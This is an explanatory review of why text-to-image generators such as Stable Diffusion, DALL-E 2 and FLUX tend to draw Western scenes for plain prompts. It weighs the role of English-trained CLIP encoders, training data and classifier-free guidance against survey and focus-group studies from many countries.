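# Western defaults in image generators and the role of English-trained CLIP encoders

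## How a prompt becomes a picture, and where a default can enter

A text-to-image generator produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Examples include DALL-E 2, Imagen, the Stable Diffusion family and the FLUX models. When a prompt names no country, culture or ethnicity (a plain prompt, such as "a wedding"), many of these generators tend to draw North American or European people, objects and settings. Stable Diffusion's developers acknowledged this Western default in the model card for version 1.5 (Hugging Face, *stable diffusion v1 5*). They wrote that "white and western cultures are often set as the default" and blamed training pictures whose captions were almost all in English.

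Critics often also blame CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a model that OpenAI trained mostly on English captions. Many generators use CLIP to encode prompts, and many developers use it to sort or score pictures. It is hard to establish whether CLIP produces the Western default, because several components turn a prompt into a picture and any of them could bias the result.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 first splits the prompt "a wedding" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A text encoder, here the text half of CLIP, turns the tokens into vectors (lists of numbers). A diffusion model then starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, using the text vectors each time. It works on a compressed version of the image, which a separate decoder expands into pixels. The finished picture shows clothes, a building and guests' faces, though the prompt specifies none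 of them.

### How CLIP learns

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained two networks side by side, one for images and one for text, on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. Each training step used a batch of N = 32,768 pairs. The two networks had to place each picture's vector close to the vector of its own caption and far from the vectors of all the other captions in the batch. With image vectors $u_i$ and caption vectors $v_j$, all scaled to length one, the loss is

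$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ji}}}\right],\qquad s_{ij}=e^{t}\,u_i\cdot v_j .$$

The product $u_i\cdot v_j$ is the cosine similarity of picture i and caption j. The temperature t is learned during training, and the researchers capped $e^{t}$ at 100 to keep training stable. The first fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right caption for picture i among all the captions in the batch, and the second is the probability it assigns to the right picture for caption i. A batch of this size holds about 1.07 billion wrong pairings, and the loss falls as their similarity drops relative to that of the right ones.

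Radford and colleagues chose this objective for its efficiency. Their first attempt, a network that predicted the caption word by word, learned to recognise objects three times more slowly than a simple baseline that ignored word order. Switching that baseline to matching whole captions made it another four times as efficient. The drawback is that the text encoder learns only the distinctions that help pick the right picture from a batch. The vector for "a wedding" will tend to be near whatever pictures people posted with similar captions, and nothing in the loss requires it to be equally distant from a church ceremony and a Hindu one. The text encoder also has a fixed vocabulary of 49,152 word pieces, and a script that was rare in training will tend to break into fragments about which the network learned little.

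### From vectors to pixels

The developers of Stable Diffusion 1 used CLIP's text encoder, which they describe on Hugging Face as a "fixed, pretrained text encoder", meaning they did not change its weights when training the generator. The encoder can also be trained together with the generator, as Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) did in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, the research on which Stable Diffusion builds. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) lists both options. Freezing the encoder is more common, mostly because it saves time, according to *A Survey of Diffusion Based Image Generation Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023). A frozen encoder keeps whatever associations CLIP's training gave it, and later training can change only how the generator uses the encoder's vectors.

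The generator reads those vectors through a mechanism called cross-attention. Rombach and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

$$Q=W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\quad K=W_K\,\tau(y),\quad V=W_V\,\tau(y).$$

Here $z_t$ is the half-finished picture at step t, $\varphi(z_t)$ is the generator's internal representation of it, and $\tau(y)$ is the set of vectors the encoder produced from the prompt y. Each location in the picture yields a query (a row of Q), and each token yields a key and a value (a row each of K and V). The softmax turns the match between a query and the keys into weights that add up to one. The d in the formula is the length of the keys and keeps the numbers in range. The location then receives the weighted average of the values, so a patch that is turning into a dress can draw heavily on the token "wedding" and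 hardly at all on "a". Zhang and colleagues describe work at Google which found that these weights govern the layout of the picture and that its structure is settled early in the denoising.

The matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ belong to the generator, which learns them from its own training pictures. The training loss of Rombach and colleagues is

$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(y))\rVert^2\right],$$

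where $\epsilon$ is the noise added to a training picture and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's guess at that noise, given the caption. A network that minimises this error reproduces, for each caption, the range of pictures that came with it, roughly in the proportions in which they came. The encoder therefore supplies something like an address, and the generator's training pictures determine what is stored there. Even a perfectly neutral vector for "a wedding" would lead to white dresses if nearly every wedding in the training set had one.

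DALL-E 2 takes a longer route. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, put a further network, the prior, between the text and the picture. With x for the picture, y for the caption and $z_i$ for the picture's CLIP vector, they split the task as

$$P(x\mid y)=P(x\mid z_i,y)\,P(z_i\mid y).$$

In DALL-E 2, a prior generates a CLIP image vector that could match the caption, and a diffusion decoder then generates a picture from that vector. CLIP stays frozen throughout. For the caption "a wedding", the prior supplies much of the detail that the caption leaves out, because its vector represents a particular kind of wedding picture before the decoder starts. Both CLIP's image encoder and its text encoder therefore shape the final picture.

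### Guidance

Nearly all of these systems add guidance, a sampling method that pushes the image away from what the generator would draw without a prompt and towards the prompt. The standard version comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they randomly withheld the condition c (the prompt, or in their own experiments an object class) from some examples, so that one network learned to denoise both with and without it. At each sampling step the network runs twice, and the sampler combines the two noise estimates:

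$$\tilde\epsilon(z,c)=(1+w)\,\epsilon(z,c)-w\,\epsilon(z).$$

With w = 0 there is no guidance, and larger values exaggerate the difference the condition makes. Ho and Salimans raised w from 0 to 4 on small pictures from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into object classes. The Inception score, which is higher when a classifier recognises the pictures with confidence, rose from 53.7 to 260.2. The FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real pictures, improved slightly to 1.55 at w = 0.1 and then worsened to 26.2 at w = 4. Individual pictures became clearer as guidance increased, but the set as a whole became more uniform.

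Whether guidance strengthens a cultural default depends partly on how the training pictures are captioned. In the idealised case, the guided distribution is proportional to $p(z\mid c)\,p(c\mid z)^w$, so guidance favours the pictures for which the caption is most probable, which are not always the most common ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of the pictures captioned "a wedding" show Western ceremonies, and that a picture of a Western ceremony is twice as likely as any other wedding picture to carry that bare caption, because people captioning the others tend to name the culture. With w = 3, the odds of a Western ceremony rise from 4 to 1 to 4 × 2³ = 32 to 1, or about 97%. If both kinds of picture carry the bare caption equally often, the odds stay at 4 to 1. Ho and Salimans stress that real networks follow the formula only loosely, but they also warn that the loss of diversity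 could do harm where parts of the data are underrepresented.

### Which encoder reads the prompt

Most earlier open models use English-trained CLIP encoders, which developers replaced gradually. Stable Diffusion 2 moved from OpenAI's CLIP to OpenCLIP, an open replication, and *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) added a second text encoder. Google had already built Imagen on T5-XXL, a large language model (see the survey *Image Generation Models*, 2026). AltDiffusion and Kandinsky 2.1 use multilingual encoders, which developers usually obtain by distillation (training a new encoder to reproduce the vectors of an existing one). FLUX.2 uses a vision-language model with 24 billion parameters from the French company Mistral (Black Forest Labs, 2025). *SoS* (Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher, 2026), which compares seven generators across 14 languages, lists the encoders of several others.

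FLUX.1's developers published no official technical documentation, so *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (Greenberg, 2025) reconstructs the design from the source code. A training guide on Mintlify lists two encoders, CLIP-L and T5-XXL, and a configuration file in a copy of the release at OneThingAI identifies the CLIP encoder as OpenAI's. Holtermann and colleagues also list CLIP-G, but the table follows the guide.

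| Model | Text encoder | Kind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | English CLIP | Hugging Face |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | OpenCLIP ViT-H | English CLIP | Holtermann and colleagues |
| Stable Diffusion XL | CLIP ViT-L and OpenCLIP ViT-bigG | English CLIP, two encoders | Holtermann and colleagues |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | CLIP-L/14, CLIP-G/14 and T5-XXL | English CLIP plus language model | Holtermann and colleagues |
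| DALL-E 2 | CLIP, plus the text encoder of the older model GLIDE | English CLIP plus a separate text encoder | Ramesh and colleagues |
| Imagen | T5-XXL | Language model | *Image Generation Models* |
| Kandinsky 2.1 | XLM-RoBERTa-Large-ViT-L-14 and CLIP ViT-L/14 | Multilingual CLIP plus English CLIP | Holtermann and colleagues |
| AltDiffusion-m9 | XLM-R | Multilingual encoder | Holtermann and colleagues |
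| Kandinsky 3 | Flan-UL2 | Language model | Holtermann and colleagues |
| FLUX.1-dev | CLIP-L and T5-XXL | English CLIP plus language model | Mintlify |
| FLUX.2-dev | Mistral model, 24 billion parameters | Vision-language model | Black Forest Labs |

If a generator that never used CLIP as its text encoder shows the same Western default, an English-trained CLIP encoder cannot be a necessary cause of that default. Such comparisons are limited because researchers can examine the internals of only those models whose weights they can obtain. When Black Forest Labs announced FLUX 3 in July 2026, it had not disclosed even the number of parameters, according to Hugging Face's *FLUX 3 Model Overview*.

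### Three effects that look alike

Discussions of Western defaults often conflate three effects that may have different causes. The Western default occurs with plain English prompts, as when the generator responds to "a wedding" by drawing a wedding, but a Western one. Loss of concept coverage occurs with prompts in other languages. If the prompt is the Amharic word for "wedding", for example, the generator may not reliably draw a wedding at all. The language cue is the effect of the prompt's language or script, apart from its meaning, on who or what appears in the picture. The Stable Diffusion 1.5 model card mentions the Western default and the poorer results for non-English prompts in consecutive sentences, so it is easy to mistake them for one problem.

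A single picture may not show why the model drew what it did. Holtermann and colleagues found trees in more than 68% of the images that Stable Diffusion drew from prompts in Finnish, although the prompts specified a person of a stated culture. The snowy forests could mean that the model missed the meaning of the words, that it recognised the language and drew Finland, or both.

The effect of the language cue is easier to see when only the script of a letter changes. In *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) took the prompt "A photo of an actress" and replaced the letter o with a near-identical character from the Korean, Oriya or Arabic script. The prompt looked the same to a human reader, but DALL-E 2 drew women with the facial features, clothing and jewellery stereotypically associated with each script. The researchers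 traced the effect to the text encoder, which is plausible because the generator receives the character only through the encoder's vectors. Their finding does not explain why the same model would settle on a Western scene when the prompt is in ordinary English.

### Why a default is not in itself an error

A picture of "a wedding" has to show a particular wedding. Even if the user doesn't mention the couple's clothes, the generator has to choose some, and any choice will belong to some traditions more than others. A single picture of a Western wedding is therefore not evidence of a fault. Finding one requires comparing the proportions across many pictures with a standard, which could be the generator's training set, weddings worldwide, or weddings where the user lives. A generator that exactly matched a training set of English-captioned web pictures would be accurate by the first standard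 but badly skewed by the second. It would have no way to meet the third when users in Lagos and Leeds both type "a wedding".

Holtermann and colleagues make a similar point about the language cue. They think it may be appropriate for the image to follow the language of a prompt such as "house of the president", but that a medieval knight should look the same whatever language the user writes in. The case for calling a Western default an error is much stronger when the prompt is marked, meaning that it names a country, culture or ethnicity. A user who asks for a Nigerian wedding has specified the culture, so a generic Western wedding doesn't match the request.

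### Where skew can enter

The text encoder is one point where a default can enter, because it may place "a wedding" closer to one tradition than to another and may represent some languages poorly.

A default can also enter through the generator's training images. Stable Diffusion 1 was trained on subsets of LAION-2B(en), a collection of web pictures with English captions. Stability AI's model card for version 2.1, *stabilityai stable diffusion 2 1*, kept the earlier warning about a white and Western default, although the model used a different CLIP encoder. This is weak evidence that the data caused the default, because nobody had run a controlled comparison and both encoders had learned from mainly English captions. The effects of the encoder and the training images are also hard to separate. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) notes that OpenAI's CLIP models were used to filter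 the two billion pairs of LAION-2B, so CLIP affected which pictures later generators learned from. For some newer models, outsiders cannot examine the data at all. The European Open Source AI Index's *FLUX* entry, for example, records no list of data sources for FLUX.2.

Skew can also come from prompt rewriting, in which a language model expands or translates the user's words before generation. Black Forest Labs recommends this step for FLUX.2 and offers to run it with the same Mistral model that encodes the text. If the rewriter turned "a wedding" into "a bride in a white gown on the steps of a chapel", the encoder would receive a prompt that already contained Western details, and an observer who saw only the original prompt might blame the wrong component.

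The last place a default can enter is the scorer, a model that rates pictures. Any bias in its ratings carries over into the output. Zhang and colleagues describe reward models such as ImageReward, which developers use to tune generators towards pictures that people prefer. The version of DALL-E 2 with a diffusion prior uses CLIP as a scorer during sampling. It generates two candidate image vectors and keeps the one that CLIP rates closer to the text.

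Researchers use scorers too, so a skewed scorer can distort the evidence as well as the pictures. Many audits rely on the CLIP score, the cosine similarity between an image's CLIP vector and a text's. Struppek and colleagues measured Stable Diffusion 1.5 with OpenCLIP to avoid judging the generator with the same CLIP model that encodes its prompts. This helps only partly, because that version of OpenCLIP was trained on LAION-2B, the dataset filtered with OpenAI's CLIP.

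## What theory says the encoder can and cannot cause

If we split generation into two steps, we can see when a neutral text encoder would still lead to pictures of Western weddings. The encoder E turns the prompt y into vectors c = E(y), and the generator samples a picture x from a distribution p(x | c). The generator has no other information about the prompt.

Suppose the generator fits its training data perfectly. For any c that occurred in training, it then samples from the pictures whose captions E maps to c:

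$$p(x\mid c)=\frac{\sum_{y:\,E(y)=c}p(y)\,p(x\mid y)}{\sum_{y:\,E(y)=c}p(y)}.$$

Here p(y) is the share of training captions that are y, and p(x | y) is the distribution of the pictures paired with them. If E gives every caption its own vectors, each sum has only one term and the right-hand side reduces to p(x | y), which doesn't depend on E. If 70% of the training pictures captioned "a wedding" are Western, then 70% of the pictures generated from that caption will be too, whether E is CLIP, T5 or a table that assigns each caption a random vector. A generator can therefore have a Western default in English even if its encoder is unbiased.

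It is fairly safe to assume that prompts stay distinct, in the narrow sense that no two get identical vectors. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves this almost surely holds for the final vectors of language models in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. A collision would need an exact coincidence among the weights, and billions of comparisons on six models found none. CLIP's text encoder restricts attention in the same way, so the reasoning probably carries over. However, different prompts can become identical before they reach the network. CLIP lower-cases its input, so "Turkey" and "turkey" become the same tokens.

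Perfect fit is a much stronger assumption, and no real generator satisfies it. The argument shows that the data alone can produce a default, but not that the encoder contributes nothing in practice.

### Defaults that come from captions

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, deliberately created a default. They trained small diffusion models on pictures of red circles, blue circles and red triangles, then asked for a blue triangle, which the models had never seen. Models trained with complete captions drew it correctly. The researchers also trained models with the word "red" removed from a growing share of the red triangles' captions. As that share grew, the models drew the requested blue triangle in purple, and when all of those captions lacked the word, they drew it in red. The models used no pretrained text encoder, and only the captions differed between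 runs.

If captions rarely mention that a wedding is Western, the word "wedding" could likewise come to imply a Western look, which might persist even when a user names another culture. The experiment used toy pictures of 32 by 32 pixels with two shapes and two colours, so it demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show how strong it is in a commercial generator.

*The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compared a full-sized model, Stable Diffusion, with its training data for 62 occupations. The study covered gender, but the captioning habit it found could easily apply to culture. People tend to mention gender in a caption when it is unusual for the occupation. Captions stated the gender for 68% of the training examples of female mechanics, against 30% for male mechanics. Pictures whose captions don't mention gender are therefore more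 skewed than the data as a whole. Women appeared in 25% of all training pictures of engineers, but in 10% of those whose captions didn't mention gender, the same share as in the generated pictures.

Seshadri and colleagues measured amplification as how many percentage points further generated pictures were from an even gender split than training pictures. It averaged 12.57 points with short prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". It fell to 4.35 when they compared the output only with training pictures whose captions resembled the prompts and had no gender words, and to 0.68 when they used the training captions themselves as prompts. The last figure is low partly because more than half of the captions stated a gender, which the model nearly always followed. Captions without gender words are a better test, and for those amplification was still small, at 2.05 points.

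Most of the apparent amplification came from comparing plain prompts with marked captions. The remaining 4.35 points for ordinary prompts could come from the encoder, the generator or differences in wording that the matching did not remove. Seshadri and colleagues say they could not isolate CLIP's share. They also used CLIP to classify gender in the pictures, so its errors could affect the measurements.

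### How an encoder can still matter

If an encoder merges two prompts by giving them the same vectors, the generator must treat them alike. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 9,000 training pictures have the caption "a wedding" and 70% of them are Western, while 1,000 have the caption "a Nigerian wedding" and none are. If E merges the two captions, the formula above gives 6,300 Western pictures in 10,000, or 63%, for either prompt. The Western share falls from 70% to 63% for the plain prompt but rises from 0% to 63% for the Nigerian one, so merging mostly harms the rarer caption. Merging would make the plain prompt's pictures more Western only if E merged it with captions whose pictures are even more Western, such as "a church wedding".

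Near-merging has a similar effect. A perfect generator could separate any two different vectors, but a real one has limited capacity and training time, and may never learn to respond to a tiny difference that matters for few pictures. In *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023) searched for sentences that CLIP places close together but another language model rates as different in meaning, such as "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups". They used GPT-4 to find patterns in these pairs and write new ones, then gave 100 new pairs to Stable Diffusion and Midjourney models. At least one picture was wrong for 80% of the pairs, compared with 20% for pairs written without the search for close vectors.

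That gap may not be due to CLIP, because Tong and colleagues also tried 27 of their prompts on DeepFloyd, a generator that uses T5, and about 71% failed there too. T5 may blur the same distinctions, or generators may struggle with negation and quantity because captions rarely depend on them. The patterns they describe include negation, number and spatial relations, so the study doesn't establish how often CLIP blurs distinctions between cultures.

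*A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Learning via Approximate Sufficient Statistics* (2025) cites an earlier result that CLIP's trained encoders are approximately sufficient statistics, meaning roughly that they keep nearly all the information linking captions to pictures. This guarantee is an average over CLIP's training data, so the encoders could lose the distinction between two ceremonies that rarely appeared there with almost no effect on the average.

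The encoder has most influence over prompts that match no training caption, which may include prompts in Amharic. For these prompts, the data do not directly determine p(x | c), so the generator has to extrapolate from captions with nearby vectors. If E places the Amharic word for "wedding" near the English one, the generator will draw a wedding, probably a Western one. If E places it near unrelated captions, concept coverage fails. If E places it near captions in the same script, the pictures may show whatever usually accompanies that script, which would produce a language cue.

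Park and colleagues observed this kind of extrapolation. Early in training, their models drew a class they had already learned when given an unseen combination. In a test on celebrity photographs, ordinary conditioning never produced women with hats, even after two million training steps, although editing the model's internal vectors did. A generator may therefore be able to draw something even when a prompt for it fails, and a failed foreign-language prompt doesn't prove that the training data lacked such pictures.

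*LightFair* (2025) makes a stronger claim against the encoder. It generated pictures for 80 occupations in Stable Diffusion and measured how far CLIP's vector for each occupation was from the average vectors of male and female pictures. Occupations with a larger difference between the two distances had a stronger gender skew in their pictures. It includes a theorem that, under certain assumptions, the generator draws all groups equally often if and only if the prompt's vector is equally far from each of them. Fine-tuning the encoder to equalise the distances reduced the skew.

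The correlation doesn't show which component caused the skew, because CLIP and Stable Diffusion both learned from captioned web pictures and could have acquired the same associations separately. The averages also came from Stable Diffusion's own pictures, so the measure isn't independent of the generator. The theorem can hold only if the generator's odds follow CLIP's distances, and they don't have to, because a generator that fits its data perfectly can attach any mixture of pictures to any vector. The fine-tuning result shows that changing the encoder can reduce a default. But moving the vector for "CEO" makes the generator use a different part of what it learned, so this change could reduce the default even if the training pictures had caused it.

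### What guidance amplifies

Guidance changes the proportions again. The idealised formula given earlier is equivalent to

$$p_w(x\mid c)\;\propto\;p(x)^{1-w}\,p(x\mid c)^{w}\;=\;p(x\mid c)\left[\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x)}\right]^{w-1},$$

where p(x) is the distribution without a prompt. Here w = 1 means no guidance, so w is one larger than in Ho and Salimans's notation. The bracket is the likelihood ratio by which guidance reweights pictures, as *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) puts it.

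Take w = 7.5 and let every picture be either Western or not. If 60% of all pictures and 70% of "wedding" pictures are Western, the guided odds of a Western picture are

$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{-6.5}\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{7.5}\approx 41\ \text{to}\ 1,$$

or about 98%. If only 55% of "wedding" pictures are Western, the odds fall to about 0.32 to 1, or 24%, although Western weddings are still the majority in the data.

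| Western share of all pictures | Western share of "wedding" pictures | Western share after guidance (w = 7.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 60% | 55% | 24% |
| 50% | 55% | 82% |

Guidance amplifies the difference between the prompt and the prompt-free average. A majority gains only if it is larger with the prompt than without.

The example simplifies by giving each picture a single property. For complete pictures, the relevant baseline is the Western share of all wedding pictures, whatever their captions. A captioning habit like the one Seshadri and colleagues found would raise the Western share of pictures captioned just "a wedding" above that baseline, as in the earlier example where guidance raised the Western share from 80% to 97%.

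Real samplers follow the formula only approximately, because they apply guidance to noisy pictures at every step. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) derives the mismatch. Suppose a noisy picture is equally likely to become either of two finished pictures. The caption has a probability of 0.2 for one and 0.8 for the other, and the formula cubes these probabilities. The correct weight for the noisy picture is the average of the cubes, 0.26, but guidance at that stage uses the cube of the average, 0.125. *What does guidance do?* (2024) gives a case where the formula yields the same distribution at every positive strength, yet the samples still change and lose diversity as guidance increases.

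The sampling process can also increase a majority's share of the images. Jin, Shi and Gu (2025), in *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, analysed prompts that match several kinds of picture. Strong guidance in the early, noisy steps pulls samples towards the weighted average of those kinds, and most samples then end up in the most common kind. In their experiments on large diffusion models, strong early guidance also reduced diversity. Their analysis fits the last row of the table, because its prompt-free distribution is a single Gaussian (a bell curve) that favours neither of the two kinds they compare.

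The size of the effect is less certain. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, solved a similar model exactly and found a limit to how strongly samples concentrate. In one dimension, with two well-separated kinds of picture in a 55:45 split, their solution implies a guided share of

$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{7.5}\;\Phi^{-1}(0.55)\right)\approx 63\%,$$

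where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The idealised formula gives 82% for the same split. The table is therefore a better guide to the direction of the change than to its size.

### Predictions

If the data produce the Western default and the encoder mainly affects how well the generator handles unfamiliar prompts, changing one component at a time should have the following effects.

| What changes | Plain English prompts | Foreign-language prompts |
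|---|---|---|
| Only the encoder, to one that also learned the foreign language | The Western share hardly moves | Concept coverage improves, and pictures move towards the English default |
| Only the training images, with the captions kept | The Western share follows the new images | Coverage hardly moves; the default changes for languages whose prompts land near English ones |

A large change in the top-left cell would be evidence that the encoder contributes to the default. For a fair test, researchers have to retrain the generator on the same captioned pictures, because a generator trained with one encoder cannot use vectors from an unrelated one. Distilling the new encoder from CLIP avoids retraining but makes the test uninformative for plain English prompts, since the new encoder reproduces CLIP's English vectors along with any bias in them.

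In theory, an encoder that understands foreign-language prompts better can make the pictures more Western. If it gave the Amharic word for "wedding" the same vector as the English word, the generator would get the right concept but no sign that the prompt was in Amharic, so it would draw whatever it draws by default for the English word. The bottom-right cell assumes that the training captions remain in English. If the new data included Amharic captions, the generator could learn what to draw for them even from oddly placed vectors, as long as those vectors were distinct enough.

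Each comparison should also include a run without guidance (w = 1). If two encoders led to Western shares of 55% and 60% in that run, then under the idealised formula the gap could be much larger at w = 7.5.

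## What viewers in different countries see: surveys and interviews

The most direct way to find out whose homes and weddings an image generator draws is to ask people in many countries whether the pictures look like what they see around them. Basu, Babu and Pruthi (2023), in *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*, asked 540 people in 27 countries about images from DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, both from 2022.

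The study used ten nouns: city, beach, house, festival, road, dress, flag, park, wedding and kitchen. These were the most common nouns in Conceptual Captions, a set of captioned pictures used to train vision models, excluding those for things that look the same everywhere, such as "sky". Some prompts named no country, such as "high definition image of a house", and others did, such as "high definition image of a typical house in Japan".

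Each participant rated 80 pictures, half from plain prompts and half from prompts naming the participant's country. For a picture of a house, for example, they rated how well the house reflected those in their surroundings, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("to a great extent"). Participants didn't know which generator had made each picture. Basu and colleagues also included four trick questions, such as a picture of mangoes presented as apples, and discarded the answers of anyone who failed them.

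### Whose surroundings the plain pictures resembled

| Country | DALL-E 2, plain | Stable Diffusion, plain | Both, plain | Both, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.24 | 3.46 | 3.35 | 3.54 |
| India | 3.44 | 3.03 | 3.24 | 3.74 |
| Canada | 2.73 | 2.91 | 2.82 | 3.62 |
| South Africa | 2.70 | 2.78 | 2.74 | 3.25 |
| Brazil | 2.65 | 2.72 | 2.69 | 3.70 |
| United Kingdom | 2.41 | 2.88 | 2.65 | 3.82 |
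| Mexico | 2.74 | 2.45 | 2.59 | 3.83 |
| Germany | 2.04 | 2.49 | 2.26 | 3.64 |
| Japan | 1.97 | 1.94 | 1.95 | 3.55 |
| Greece | 1.92 | 1.97 | 1.94 | 3.43 |
| Average of all 27 | 2.34 | 2.44 | 2.39 | 3.49 |

The plain pictures most resembled the United States, closely followed by India. The margin of error on India's score is 0.41, so the order of the two is uncertain, and on DALL-E 2 alone India came first. The other 25 countries all averaged below 3. The American lean was clearest for houses. Participants in the United States and Canada gave DALL-E 2's plain houses an average of 3.95, compared with 2.09 from everyone else.

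These results only partly fit the phrase "Western default". The 15 European countries in the survey averaged 2.28, below the overall mean, and Germany scored lower than Brazil, Mexico and South Africa. Basu and colleagues found no correlation between a country's score and its GDP per head (−0.03), and no significant difference between rich Western countries and the rest. Scores did correlate with population (0.64), perhaps because populous countries contribute more training pictures, although Japan, with over 120 million people, came second from last. India and the United States, the two most populous countries in the sample, could account for much of the correlation.

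Basu and colleagues approached residents of 88 countries but received two responses from Nigeria, two from Indonesia, one from Pakistan and none from Egypt, Ethiopia or the Philippines. South Africa is the only African country in the results. The survey therefore can't show how people in most poor countries see the default, and including them might have changed the results. Online crowdworkers also may not be typical of their own countries.

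The scores also reflect more than geography. Each participant saw only two plain pictures per noun from each generator, so one distinctive picture could strongly affect the scores. A flag, for instance, is either the participant's own or another country's. If the plain flags were American, a rating of 5 instead of 1 on that noun would by itself add 0.4 to the American average. Participants also said that a picture's realism had moderately influenced their ratings. For Stable Diffusion's plain pictures, ratings of realism and resemblance had a correlation of 0.62, so some low scores may mean only that the picture looked unrealistic.

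### What naming the country changed

When the prompt named the country, the average score rose from 2.39 to 3.49, with increases in every country. The gain was 1.44 points for DALL-E 2 and 0.75 for Stable Diffusion. Some of it may be due to the word "typical", which appeared only in the prompts that named a country. Scores also differed much less between countries when the prompt named the country, ranging from 3.10 in New Zealand to 3.83 in Mexico, compared with 1.94 to 3.35 when it didn't.

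Participants rated only pictures meant for their own country, so India's surprising position could reflect generous ratings rather than well-suited pictures. Generosity should raise scores by similar amounts whether or not the prompt names the country, so it should largely cancel out in the gain from adding the name. The United States gained least (0.19 points), followed by India (0.50) and South Africa (0.51), so India still looks close to the default. On DALL-E 2 alone, however, the United States gained 0.32 and India 0.56, which makes India's first place there less convincing. A small gain isn't conclusive, since it can also mean that the generator draws the named country badly.

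The gains for countries like Japan are the most useful result for judging the encoder's role. Japan's score rose from 1.95 to 3.55 when the English prompt named the country, so both generators could draw fairly Japanese scenes. The text encoder must have passed on the country's name, and each generator must have learned something about what goes with it. A lack of information about Japan therefore can't explain why the pictures made without the country's name looked so unlike it. The captioning habit described earlier could explain this, but so could an encoder that placed "a house" close to American pictures.

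Both generators used CLIP, so the survey can't separate these explanations. It does show that two generators with CLIP text encoders can respond very differently to a country's name. Their scores did not differ significantly on prompts that named no country, but DALL-E 2 scored about 0.6 points higher on prompts that named one. The cause could be its training pictures, its prior or its version of CLIP.

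### Western and regional defaults in South Asia

Even with the country named, an average of 3.49 can include many pictures that don't reflect that country well. *AI's Regimes of Representation* (Qadri, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) examined such failures in focus groups with 36 people who knew Pakistan (15), India (13) or Bangladesh (8) well. Participants proposed prompts in a survey, and the researchers turned these into a set of 120. They randomly assigned each prompt to two of four generators (DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen and Parti) and kept the first two pictures from each. In a second session, participants discussed the pictures for four or five prompts.

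Plain prompts again produced Western scenes. "Toddler in marketplace" gave several pictures of white toddlers in Western-style grocery shops, and "A photo of a house of worship" gave American-looking churches in Imagen and Parti. Imagen uses T5-XXL instead of CLIP, so a generator can show a Western default without a CLIP text encoder. This evidence is only a few pictures from one prompt, and it doesn't rule out that CLIP adds to the default in generators that use it.

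White people also appeared when the prompt specified a South Asian setting, as in "People eating street food in Lahore" and "People celebrating Holi". For "Children eating fried street food in Varanasi", DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion produced several light-skinned children. These results are compatible with the large gains Basu and colleagues measured, because their prompts named a whole country and asked mostly for objects and places, whereas the South Asian prompts asked for people and often named only a city or a festival. Four pictures per prompt are also too few to show how often the failure occurs, as Qadri and colleagues acknowledge.

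Participants from Pakistan and Bangladesh described a second default, in which India represented the whole region. They thought the clothes in pictures of a "South Asian family" looked Indian. Pictures for "Bangladeshi Language Day" contained Hindi text instead of Bengali script, and soldiers in pictures of the Bangladesh Liberation War wore turbans that reminded one participant of the Indian army. The Indian groups raised this less forcefully, but they saw a similar problem within India. Pictures of "Indian food" showed North Indian food, and pictures of "Indian cultural dancers" showed upper-caste dances.

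This substitution could come from a text encoder that represents "Bangladeshi" and "Indian" almost identically, or from a training set with few pictures of Bangladesh. Qadri and colleagues say they didn't vary the wording of their prompts systematically and so can't infer why particular pictures appeared.

Even when a prompt produced the right place, the images could show a narrow version of it. The prompt "People spending their day in Peshawar" produced dusty streets, and a Pakistani participant noted the absence of the city's markets, frescoes and old woodwork. Other participants compared the pictures to tourist photographs or said they looked fifty years out of date. A rating survey could miss this problem, because a participant might give a high score to a stereotyped street that is recognisably in the right country.

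### The standard breakfast

The most recent of these studies, *Back to the Communities* (Kiden, Peter and colleagues, 2025), involved 59 people from 19 countries and used Google's Gemini web app. In March and April 2025 the researchers held three online workshops with 34 people, 29 of whom described themselves as experts in a relevant field. Groups started with a general prompt, then added cultural details. "Standard breakfast" almost always produced North American bacon and eggs, and one group needed several attempts to get a north-east Indian breakfast.

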